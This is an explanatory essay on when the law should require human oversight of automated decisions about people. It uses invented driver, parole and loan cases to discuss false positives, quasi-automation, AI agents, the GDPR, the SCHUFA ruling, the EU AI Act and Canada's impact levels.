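# Where human oversight of automated decisions about people and animals should be required

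## How software comes to decide about a person

An automated decision system is software that produces a decision, a score or a recommendation about an individual. Companies and public bodies use such systems to sort job applications, approve credit, check benefit claims and block accounts. Some use machine learning, and others apply a fixed rule, such as one that stops a benefit once declared income passes a set sum. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), covers both kinds, because a person who loses a benefit loses just as much whether a simple rule or a neural network made the decision. The provider builds the software and the deployer uses it to make decisions about people, though one company may do both.

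Most of the dispute over these systems concerns significant decisions, which have a legal effect on a person or a comparably serious effect, such as loss of income, liberty, care or credit. An adverse decision is one that goes against the person it concerns. The decision in the invented case below is both significant and adverse.

### One suspension, step by step

Ana delivers restaurant meals by car for a platform. One Tuesday evening the app locks her out. People at the company made every choice that led to the lockout, though nobody there has looked at her file.

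The app records where Ana's phone is and when she accepts an order, collects it and marks it delivered. Somebody decided months earlier to use these records in a fraud detector. The records leave out a good deal, including the reasons for delays. A kitchen running forty minutes late and a tower block with a broken lift both appear as a slow trip.

Then somebody chose a target, the thing the software tries to predict. The company wanted to predict fraud, but fraud depends on intention, which no phone sensor measures, so it needed a stand-in. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026) describes one for delivery work, a pattern of frequent trips that take much longer than the GPS estimate and than other deliveries in the same city. Another common stand-in is the past verdicts of the company's own fraud staff. The detector then learns to reproduce those verdicts, including the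 mistakes. Such verdicts can be unreliable. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (Palma, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that looks for hijacked advertising accounts. On a set of hard cases, trained reviewers agreed with Meta's specialists about 84% of the time, and the specialists' opinion was the only standard available for judging which answers were right.

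The detector scores Ana's recent trips at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, just above the cut-off of 0.90. A risk manager picked that cut-off, or perhaps left the provider's default in place. The score looks like a probability but may not be one. If the detector is calibrated, roughly nine in ten of the drivers it scores at about 0.9 are cheating, and somebody has to check this against actual outcomes. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 18 sources on language models in fraud work and found none that reported calibration evidence.

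A rule written by the operations team then immediately suspends any account that scores above the cut-off. The same score could have triggered a warning, a hold on one payment, or a message asking Ana what happened. The people who set the cut-off may never have met the people who wrote the rule, and quite possibly nobody ever decided that a driver with Ana's record should lose her work.

A notice arrives in the app with a link to appeal. Under its Colorado policy, Uber gives drivers 30 days to appeal and promises an answer within 14 days, unless circumstances outside its control delay it. If Ana's platform followed the same timetable, she could lose two weeks' earnings even if she appealed the same night and won.

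A human could be involved at any of these points. The staff who choose the data, the target and the cut-off shape thousands of cases without seeing them. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, does not count their work as involvement in the individual decision. In *Meaningful human involvement*, a report on recruitment software, it reasons that design happens long before any real decision and so cannot alter a specific outcome. A reviewer could open Ana's trips and ring the restaurant before or after the suspension. Without either review, Ana's suspension is a solely automated decision, one that takes effect with no meaningful human involvement in the individual case. There are real examples of systems designed with and without human review. Uber promises on its *Fraud activities* page to review cases manually before any deactivation, while CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports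 that the Dutch regulator fined Uber after finding that it had suspended drivers for suspected fraud with no human intervention.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector can flag an honest driver, which is called a false positive, or miss a driver who is cheating, which is called a false negative. The flag on Ana, who was delayed by a slow kitchen, is a false positive.

Suppose the platform has 10,000 drivers and 100 of them cheat. The detector correctly flags 95% of the cheats and wrongly flags 5% of the honest drivers. It therefore flags 95 of the 100 cheats and 495 of the 9,900 honest drivers, so 84% of the 590 flagged drivers have done nothing wrong.

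The result surprises most people who meet it for the first time, because "95% accurate" sounds as though a flag ought to be right 95% of the time. The missing ingredient is the base rate, the share of cheats among all drivers. Write *p* for the base rate, *c* for the share of cheats the detector catches and *f* for the share of honest drivers it flags. The share of flags that are right is then

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

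When *p* is tiny, there are so many more honest people than guilty ones that false flags outnumber correct ones even if *f* is small. In the last row of the table, the detector is the same but cheating is ten times as common.

| Setting (10,000 drivers) | Cheats caught | Cheats missed | Honest drivers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 cheats, cut-off 0.90 | 95 | 5 | 495 | 16% |
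| 1 in 100 cheats, cut-off 0.97 | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% |
| 1 in 10 cheats, cut-off 0.90 | 950 | 50 | 450 | 68% |

The stricter cut-off in the middle row spares about 400 honest drivers but lets 25 more cheats through. No cut-off removes both kinds of error, so whoever picks it also decides whether drivers like Ana or the platform and its customers bear the mistakes.

A real test showed the same pattern as the invented numbers above. Palma and colleagues ran an AI agent over 397 advertising accounts that were hard to judge. The agent caught 46 of the 50 hijacked accounts but wrongly flagged 138 others, so three in four flags were wrong. In 109 of those 138 cases, a business had changed its ads, language or target countries, as hijackers also do. When the researchers let a second, stricter stage decide, false alarms fell to 41, but the number of hijacked accounts caught also fell, to 33. The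 agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, and a current model might well do better. But if an offence is rare enough, most of the flags would still be wrong.

### When a recommendation works as a decision

Suppose the platform gets complaints and changes the design so that the detector only puts the word "suspend" next to a driver's name, and an employee clicks to confirm. Formally, the software now recommends and a human decides.

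*Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) starts from the work of the legal scholar Bygrave. He describes a decision about a person as the adoption of a particular attitude or stance towards that person, as distinct from the steps that prepare or support it. On that account, a recommendation is material for someone who has not yet taken a stance and could still take a different one. Whether the employee at the platform is in that position depends on how they handle recommendations in practice, rather than on their place in the organisation chart.

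Most of the employers that the ICO examined in recruitment believed their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and picked candidates by hand. The ICO describes a manager who sees each applicant's answers alongside a red, amber or green rating. Although trained to review everyone, the manager reads the greens first, gets to some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button. The same tool can therefore support a manager's decisions about applicants rated green while deciding to reject those rated red in the same hiring round.

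The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement and links it to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it. It advises deployers to treat a system as if it were deciding on its own when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

An employee who confirms 98 flags out of 100 may be approving them without thinking, or the detector may be excellent. The base rate helps distinguish the two. Only about 16 in 100 flags from Ana's detector are right, so an employee who examined the files properly would reject most of them, and a 98% confirmation rate would mean the employee's review was adding nothing. Without an independent estimate of how often the flags are right, the confirmation rate is almost impossible to interpret.

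Deployers also defend a system by pointing to a later human step. The UK Home Office used a tool to sort visa applications into streams, and *When is a decision automated?* recounts its defence that the tool was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office promised a review and dropped the tool in August 2020, before a court could hear the case. But sorting can strongly influence the outcome if it determines how closely anyone examines a case afterwards. Binns and Veale, in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, point out that an early automated step can rule out some outcomes regardless of later human input. Ana's score may have affected her before she was locked out. If the platform also uses it to rank drivers for the better-paid orders, she had been losing money for weeks without any notice. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* argues that a series of automated steps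 like these may together amount to one decision, because flagging or downranking changes a person's standing and therefore their access to later opportunities.

### Software that acts in many steps

Ana's case has one score and one rule. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes an AI agent as a system that takes a series of actions across connected tools and data sources to reach a goal, with little or no human involvement in the intermediate steps. Many current agents use a large language model to choose the next step.

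Meta's system assesses accounts using an agent with 31 tools, each of which looks up something specific, such as the age of a web domain or a pattern of payments. The agent picks a tool, reads the result, and picks again, for at most 25 steps, then gives a verdict and a structured list of findings. A separate stage, made of rules and probabilities learned from specialists' past judgments, uses the findings to make the final decision, which can differ from the agent's verdict. According to Palma and colleagues, this stage decides automatically in live use, and human reviewers routinely check only some managed accounts, where a false positive would do a real business the most damage.

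Several parts of this system could be said to decide whether an account has been hijacked. The agent reaches a verdict, but learned rules can overturn it. The specialists who wrote the agent's checklist told it to presume innocence unless the evidence was strong, and that instruction may have settled some cases in advance. The order of the look-ups also matters, because in half of the reviews the agent stopped after at most one tool call. *Agentic artificial intelligence*, a guide from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, makes the general point that an agent's decisions emerge from chains of inference spread over several agents and tools, so the people responsible for them struggle to follow how they were reached.

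An error in one step can also carry into later steps. If each step is right 98% of the time and no later step corrects an earlier mistake, every step will be right in about 82% of ten-step investigations and about 60% of 25-step ones. Real agents sometimes catch their own mistakes, so these figures are pessimistic. Finding the faulty step afterwards may be the harder problem. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* gives the hypothetical example of a lettings company whose agent judges a prospective tenant on false information. If the agent chose its own sources and drew further inferences from them, both the original error and its effects could be hard to trace and correct.

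An agent that logs every look-up gives a reviewer more to work with than a score of 0.91 alone, and Meta's second stage uses rules that a person can read and delete. Whether an agent is easier or harder to check than a score depends on what its builders chose to record.

### Five forms a limit can take

Lawmakers can constrain a system like Ana's in five ways, and most real regimes mix them.

The bluntest option is a ban. It may cover a whole use, such as suspensions based on a fraud score, or only one input, such as a type of data. A ban needs no reviewers, but it also loses whatever the detector did well.

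The next checks are tests, impact assessments and outside review, done before the system handles real cases. A test on old trips might show that the detector flags drivers who serve tower blocks twice as often as other drivers. Canada's federal government makes its institutions publish an impact assessment and the findings of a peer review before launch. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that it also requires a human to make the final decision at the two highest levels of impact. Checks done before launch can become outdated because drivers, maps and fraudsters all change afterwards.

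With prior review, a human examines the case before the decision takes effect, so Ana keeps working while somebody reads her file. At ten minutes a file, reviewing the 590 flags in the example takes about 98 hours of paid work, and the 95 real cheats carry on until a reviewer reaches them. A deployer can shorten the queue with a referral threshold, a level of risk or doubt above which a case goes to a human, but the choice of threshold then determines which cases a human sees.

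In an appeal, a human reviews the decision after it is made, at the request of the person affected. This takes less of reviewers' time because they see only the cases people complain about. In the example, though, all 495 honest drivers lose their work before any review, and those who never open the notice, or cannot understand it, stay suspended.

Supervision means that a human watches the system as a whole and can step in or stop it, without approving each case. A supervisor might see suspensions triple the day after a map update and switch the rule off. A reviewer reading one file at a time would be unlikely to spot that increase. But if Ana's case is a one-off, a supervisor will probably miss it.

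The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), on platform work, applies all five to people in Ana's position. It bars platforms from using these systems to process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations. It classes the systems as high-risk processing, so platforms must carry out a data-protection impact assessment and seek workers' views for it. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers, using staff who have the authority to override those decisions and are protected from dismissal for doing so. Workers can demand an explanation and a review. Any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account "shall be taken by a human being", but this clause does not specify what that person must look at before deciding.

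## Reasons for requiring a human decision

The purpose of having a person decide on a suspension determines what that person must look at first. They need the evidence and the power to change the result if their job is to catch mistakes, but not if it is only to take the blame. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine possible jobs and complain that policymakers rarely state which one they have in mind.

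| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Put right mistakes, bias or advice that does not fit the case | A doctor who knows that this patient refuses blood transfusions |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A pilot whose autopilot puts the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A judge who explains the length of a sentence |
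| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | A judge who hears a defendant before sentencing |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | A doctor who makes the final choice after software recommends a treatment |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk | A reviewer whose work nobody ever checks |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader who must approve each automated trade |
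| "Warm body" | Keep a job | A driver who stays in the cab of an automated lorry |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A tax adviser who types a client's answers into software |

One person often fills several roles, and the duties of one can obscure that person's interest in another. For example, a profession that wants to protect its jobs will find it easy to argue that the public needs its members to catch errors.

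We can use one parole case to test six arguments for requiring a human decision. Suppose Ray has served six years of a ten-year sentence for robbery. Software trained on the records of past prisoners estimates a 30% chance that he will be arrested for a new violent offence within three years. The parole service refuses release to anyone above 25%.

### Catching errors

The most familiar argument rests on two premises: the system makes mistakes, and a human reviewer will correct more mistakes than they introduce. Nobody disputes the first. The second depends on three numbers. Call the share of the system's wrong decisions that a reviewer corrects the detection rate, *d*, and the share of its right decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes the false override rate, *o*. If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, review reduces the total number of mistakes only when

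*de* > *o*(1 − *e*)

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of the wrong ones but spoils 5% of the right ones. The reviewer fixes 50 decisions and spoils 45, a net gain of only five. If the provider then improves the system so that only 50 decisions are wrong, the same reviewer fixes 25 and spoils about 48. The review now adds more errors than it removes, even though the reviewer is no less accurate than before.

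When an automated system is bad enough, almost any human reviewer will improve its decisions. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud and then take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of these accusations wrong. Of the accusations a human had reviewed, 44% were wrong, which is still terrible but much better, assuming the two groups of cases were comparable.

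If an automated system is good, the argument can instead favour letting it decide. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) cites a forecast that using software instead of judges at domestic violence arraignments could cut the rate of repeat offending from 20% to 10%. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers who overrode risk scores made the predictions less accurate.

The argument from error mostly stops applying once machines err less than people, but a reviewer who would do worse than the software alone can still help if they make different mistakes from the software. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. An official who looked into it found the mistake, which took no skill at prediction. In Ray's case, a board member who tries to guess whether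 30% should really be 20% will probably make things worse. But checking that the convictions on the file are Ray's is worthwhile even if the software is excellent.

### What the rule left out

People design a rule or a model before a case arises, so they cannot allow for every fact that might matter in it. If fairness requires somebody to consider those facts, that person has to look at the case itself and be free to depart from the rule.

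Suppose Ray's score is high because of two disciplinary offences, both for refusing to return to his wing. He refused because another prisoner there had threatened to stab him. The software records the offences but has no field for the threat.

An engineer could add a field for a missing fact. Huq argues that if the facts people raise on appeal matter, the deployer should repair the system for everybody, and that a series of individual reviews may delay the repair. Where the law makes only a closed list of facts relevant, as a speed limit does, a new fact cannot change the result. Software has also become less dependent on fixed fields. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a tool in Nevada that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals from hearing transcripts and documents. A tool like that can receive unusual facts about a claimant even if nobody planned for them.

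The philosophical version of the argument applies even when no data is missing. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgment can serve individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. A system that learned from past prisoners is generalising from them, however much information it has about Ray. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, likewise argues that judges' growing use of predictive algorithms, which rely on patterns in a population, is incompatible with the law's commitment to evaluating each person carefully.

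People seem to generalise too. An experienced board member has met hundreds of prisoners like Ray and surely compares him with them. Letting people depart from the rule can also make decisions less consistent. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes the conflict officials face between treating everyone alike and responding to each person's circumstances. American federal judges gained more freedom in 2005, when the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory. By one estimate that Huq cites, differences between judges then doubled, and a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could receive six extra months. Binns, too, recognises that the uneven use of human judgment is a problem for his view.

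Huq allows a narrower version. If a laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time, its owner, who is out, may believe the screen is blue because of the odds. A friend who walks past believes it because she sees it. If the screen had been red, the friend would have known, but the owner would still have believed it was blue. Similarly, statistics about men with Ray's record would be the same whether or not he had committed a particular robbery. They can support a prediction about him, but they are a poor basis for blaming him for the robbery. This version therefore has more force at sentencing, which is partly about blame, than in parole decisions, which are mostly about prediction. Even at sentencing, it calls for evidence about the individual, which software could in principle weigh.

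The argument from individual justice is therefore strongest where the law leaves a question open, such as what punishment somebody deserves, and very weak where the law lists the facts that count.

### Somebody to answer for it

When a decision wrongs somebody, someone should have to explain it, make amends or accept the blame, and software cannot do any of that. But an organisation can answer for a decision that none of its employees took, so it does not quite follow, as is usually concluded, that a human must make the decision. Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that European data protection law makes the organisation in charge of the data responsible, and treats its reviewers as people acting on its behalf. The head of the parole service, for example, could answer for the decision to refuse Ray parole without having opened his file.

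These reasons do not weaken as software improves. If a system is wrong only once in a million cases, the person it wrongs still has a claim to an explanation.

A rule that puts a person next to an automated system can make accountability worse. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the nearest human can take the blame for a system they barely controlled. This protects the technology and the people who built it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

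Elish's clearest case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the automation handed control to the pilots, two of whom had spent most of their flying hours monitoring systems like this one. The crew pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus knew of the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors. The autopilot had worked correctly by the standards of its certification, because it had handed control to the pilots.

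Human operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish points out that the operators could not see that anything was wrong, and that investigators had months to find the fault before the story became public. A crumple zone is more likely when an accident makes headlines immediately and the operator could see the problem but do little about it.

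Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals could put its referees in this position. The tool drafts the ruling and a referee reviews and signs it, with the stated aim of cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. If the referee disagrees with the draft, the agency investigates the discrepancy, so a referee in a hurry has a reason to agree, and would struggle to defend the reasoning afterwards. Crootof and colleagues argue that a person can fairly be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. In a system like Nevada's, the managers who chose the tool and set the pace fit that description better than the referee who signs.

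### Respect for the person judged

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who built the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers certain tasks, such as judging and psychotherapy, even if computers can do them. He granted that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision in court, but objected that it would do so on grounds no human should accept, since it has not lived a human life and cannot understand one as a person can. Because greater accuracy could not answer this objection, it would still apply as computers improve, but it is also hard to know what evidence would count against it.

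Later writers usually put the point in terms of dignity. If, as Bygrave holds, a decision about a person is a stance towards that person, then perhaps only someone who can recognise a person can properly make it. On this view, software that makes decisions about people treats them as objects, however good the decisions are. Huq is impatient with the word "dignity" and cites a survey that found five meanings of it in US Supreme Court opinions. Huq also doubts that human judges are more respectful than software. A welfare applicant who has to describe private failures to a rushed and hostile official may well prefer a form, and users of the therapy chatbot Woebot found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged.

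Brennan-Marquez and Henderson propose in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that anyone who dispenses justice should be, in the words of a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, "eligible to be subject to the laws he or she applies". A parole board member could commit a robbery and later come before the board as a prisoner, but software could not. This seems a good reason to keep humans in criminal courts, where judges act in the name of their fellow citizens, but a much weaker reason to have a human consider a credit card application.

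Public opinion gives the argument only limited support. In two experiments, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) asked 7,651 participants to judge the fairness of decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants rated human decisions as fairer than algorithmic ones, but the gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. Among Black liberals, the gap only narrowed. The researchers call the danger of such token review "human-washing". If the only aim were for Ray to feel respected, it would be enough for a board member to glance at his score and nod. Anyone who finds that unsatisfactory must think Ray is owed real attention, whether or not he can tell the difference.

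### Arguing with whoever decides

The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in 2008 that automated decisions threaten due process because the people affected often receive no notice and no real chance to inspect or challenge the decision. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban ask why American law requires notice and a hearing. Courts commonly answer that hearings prevent mistakes, but a hearing also lets people tell their side of the story before an institution decides who they are. Better predictions do not replace that, so this argument would still apply even if the argument from error no longer did.

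Levitina adds that a challenge to an automated decision cannot logically end with another automated decision, but this doesn't seem to follow. Other judges decide an appeal from one judge's ruling, and people don't generally find that illogical. Similarly, a second, better automated system could read Ray's account of the threat and lower his score.

But Ray may need to dispute the rule itself. He could argue that 25% is too strict, or that hiding from a man with a knife should never count as misconduct. Someone with authority over the rule has to hear that argument and reply to it. A reviewer who can only correct scores is not enough, nor is a clerk who can only report the computer's result.

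Appeals also have drawbacks that are easy to overlook when the appellant is sympathetic. Huq expects wealth, education and social class to influence who appeals, and some undeserving appellants to win. In a bail case, wrongly granting an appeal can lead to a serious violent crime. These risks are a good reason to take care over who hears appeals and how, but they don't show that Ray should have no person to appeal to.

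### Slowness as a restraint

Officials use a power more when it is easier to use, and we want them to use some powers sparingly. Requiring a person to examine every case makes a power harder to use. Michigan eventually reversed 44,000 fraud cases, and an agency that had to pay somebody to read each file could hardly have made so many accusations so quickly. This reason applies even if the software is accurate, because a government that could punish every minor offence without error would still worry many people.

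Huq accepts the mechanism and grants that it might justify keeping a human in control of lethal drones if that kept their use down. But requiring a human decision slows good uses of power as well as bad ones, and a legislature could restrain an agency in other ways, such as limiting its budget. Huq also doubts that individual rights do much to correct an imbalance of power between scattered people and a large institution.

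Requiring a human to review a refusal to release Ray before it takes effect protects his liberty, but requiring the same review for a decision to release him keeps him in prison while he waits.

### The case against a general right

Huq argues more broadly against a universal right to a human decision whenever the state uses software to hand out benefits or burdens. Because people already choose the data and goals of these systems, such a right can only mean human judgment after the system has classified someone. Huq finds that none of the possible grounds he considers (accuracy, participation, reason-giving, individual treatment and wider social effects) justifies the right in every case, and suggests a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. This would require sound training data and good performance, with due process, privacy and equality built in. The Regulatory Review's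 *A Right to a Better Decision* interprets the proposal as a right to better decisions, whether by humans or machines, and says the public's preference for humans may fade.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) reply that human failings do not mean that machines are the solution. Automated systems favour information that can be quantified, and leaving out the rest changes the nature of the decision. If a parole board used to ask whether a prisoner had changed, and the software calculates how often men like him are arrested, then their error rates are for answers to different questions.

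Huq also concedes that machines are not suited to decisions with an ethical component, and many questions that courts settle have one. Huq argues that a mistake alone does not show that anyone has wronged a person like Catherine Taylor, since criminal law also accepts some wrongful convictions. This comparison is weak because a wrongly convicted person has had a trial and can appeal. The right under discussion would give Taylor something similar.

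Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers have justified new human rights by relying on broad political support as well as moral claims and an analysis of the problem. A right to a human decision might therefore win acceptance without a single principle that covers every case. Huq still seems correct that, in principle, there is no general right to a human decision. The arguments for narrower duties mostly hold, and each duty covers different decisions.

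### One prisoner, several procedures

Suppose tests show that the parole software predicts reoffending better than the board does. On the argument from error, the board should follow the score and have a clerk check that the file is Ray's. Individual justice requires a board member to hear about the threat before deciding, and to be free to release a man whose score is 30%. For answerability, it may be enough to have an official who chose the software and the 25% rule, even if that official never meets Ray. Respect requires a hearing whatever the outcome, while contestability requires one only if the service refuses him parole, and an appeal would be enough if the person hearing it can question the rule. Restraint suggests that software may release prisoners by itself, but only a human may decide to keep them in prison.

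No single procedure satisfies all of these. A board that can ignore the score will probably release more people who go on to offend, or hold more who would not have. Crootof and colleagues think that respect and justification might be worth such errors in sentencing, even if an algorithm could predict reoffending better than a judge. Allowing this discretion may mean losing most of the accuracy that the software offers. A review of the evidence by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found that AI aids had made little or no difference to pretrial and sentencing decisions.

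People disagree much less about whether to require a human for some other kinds of decisions. When a bank's software freezes a card for an hour over a suspicious payment, the customer needs a quick way to correct a mistake but can probably do without a hearing. When a city chooses which water pipes to dig up, it is not judging anybody, so the case for human or automated decisions depends almost entirely on which makes fewer errors. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective pipes. In 2018 the city gave up the tool under pressure from residents, went back to human judgment, and found far fewer defective pipes.

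## How laws define the decisions that need a human

Legislators have to specify in advance which of millions of decisions need a human, in words that a bank's compliance department can apply. They can't consider the reasons for human judgment case by case, as a parole board can. They usually choose a trigger, such as the kind of decision or the role of software in it, and impose a duty when it is met. The duty is often weaker than people expect, and most triggers miss some decisions that need a human.

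Suppose Leila asks a bank for a €9,000 loan to replace her car. The bank buys a credit score from an agency, which rates her 41 out of 100, partly because its records wrongly show an unpaid phone bill. The bank's software refuses everyone below 50 and sends her the refusal within seconds. Whether anyone has to look at her application depends heavily on where she lives.

### The European rule and its exceptions

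The European rule began with France's 1978 data protection law, which barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. Public bodies and companies could use a profile for such a decision, but not as the *sole* basis. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive adopted this weaker rule for everyone and limited it to software meant to evaluate "personal aspects" such as creditworthiness or performance at work.

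The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, replaced the directive in 2018. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The software no longer has to evaluate personal aspects for the right to apply, so a decision made by a fixed rule about income seems to count too.

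Article 22 is a prohibition, so the bank has to comply even if Leila has never heard of it. The phrase "right not to be subject" could mean that people must object before they get any protection, but Europe's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines they adopted in 2018, and the EU's Court of Justice later agreed.

The prohibition has three elements, and a deployer that avoids any one of them avoids the whole rule.

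The UK Home Office defended its visa tool by arguing that the software did not make decisions, and the credit agency in the SCHUFA case below made a similar argument.

Under the 2018 guidelines, a decision is **solely automated** unless a reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant data. But Article 22 doesn't set a minimum time per file or require the reviewer to keep a record. The bank is the first to judge whether its own staff do enough, and Leila can't see whether anyone opened her file.

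The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers those with **a legal or similarly significant effect**. Cancelling a contract or denying a benefit has a legal effect. The preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so Leila's case fits easily. It is much harder to apply the rule to small harms that add up, such as a driver getting slightly worse orders every day.

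Article 22(2) of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. A government can therefore pass a law permitting itself to automate a decision, provided the law contains suitable safeguards. A bank can't easily rely on consent, because the GDPR requires people to give it freely, and an applicant with no other way to get a loan hardly does so. The exceptions are narrower for sensitive data, such as health records.

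A bank that relies on contract or consent must still let Leila obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the refusal. In practice, Article 22 often gives a borrower an appeal only if she asks for one, so calling it a right to a human decision overstates it.

### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) began with a refusal much like Leila's. A lender turned down an applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and delete any errors. SCHUFA supplied the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weights, which it called a trade secret. It argued that it only informed lenders, who made the decisions themselves.

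If the Court of Justice had accepted this argument, neither company would have had to explain the score to OQ, because the lender didn't know how it was calculated and the agency, which did, would not have counted as making a decision. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

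The ruling puts the duty on the company that can explain the score. It also makes it much harder to avoid Article 22 by having a bank clerk review the file, because the agency makes the relevant decision before any clerk sees it. The reasoning seems to apply to other companies that sell scores, such as firms that screen tenants or job applicants. An agency that makes such decisions needs one of the three exceptions, and it often has no contract with the people it scores. The court seriously doubted that the German statute on credit scoring could serve as the legal authorisation, but left that question to German judges.

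The weak point is that the court did not quantify "draws strongly". Suppose Leila's bank refuses 96 of every 100 applicants who score below 50. The score looks decisive, but loan officers who read the same debts without it might refuse the same people. The bank could test this by giving its officers a sample of those files with the scores hidden. If they still refuse about 90 in 100, the score adds little, but if they refuse only 55, the score is determining the outcome in a large share of cases. The ruling does not require a bank to run such a test, so a bank can avoid finding out how much the score affects its decisions.

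### Lists of uses

Annex III of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, lists uses that legislators consider high-risk in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. Software that assesses people's creditworthiness is on the list. The listing depends on what the software is for, so a provider can't get its credit-scoring software off the list by adding a clerk to the process.

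The duties that follow apply mostly to the system as a whole. The provider must manage risks, test the software and design it so that people can oversee it. A lender must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system. These duties don't guarantee that anyone will read Leila's application before the bank refuses it.

Annex III of the AI Act covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not for home or car insurance. Its entry on creditworthiness exempts software that detects financial fraud, so the entry would not apply if the bank had refused Leila because such software had flagged her identity as possibly false. The AI Act also excludes software that only executes rules written by people, such as "refuse below €1,500 a month", though the GDPR covers such a rule. It is less clear whether the AI Act covers the simple statistical scorecards that many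 lenders still use.

Listed software is also exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares a human assessment. A provider can decide for itself that its product qualifies, as long as it documents why. The exemption does not cover profiling, meaning automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour, so the rules should still apply to personal credit scoring.

Article 5 of the AI Act contains a shorter list of banned practices, and the bans have applied since February 2025. The list includes inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and social scoring that leads to harmful treatment in an unrelated context. A bank that marked Leila down for her quarrels with neighbours could violate the ban on social scoring, even if a senior manager approved every refusal. Human involvement matters more in the ban on predicting crime. Police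 may not use AI to predict that someone will offend based solely on a profile or personality traits, but they may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime.

The bans are in force, but the high-risk duties are not. EU legislators agreed in May to postpone the duties from August 2026 because they feared that technical standards and guidance would not be ready in time. According to Mondaq's *April/May Data Wrap*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The change became final on 29 June 2026, when the EU adopted the AI part of its simplification package (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). A system already in use when the duties start will mostly stay exempt until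 its design changes significantly, which gives lenders a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. Leila has to rely mainly on Article 22 for at least another year.

### Grades of impact

Canada's federal government grades each system by the harm it could do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers both software that helps officials decide and software that decides for them. A department answers a long questionnaire about the system, and the answers produce a score as a percentage of the maximum.

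| Level | Score | Expected effect of the decisions | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, likely reversible | Software alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A human makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A human makes the final decision |

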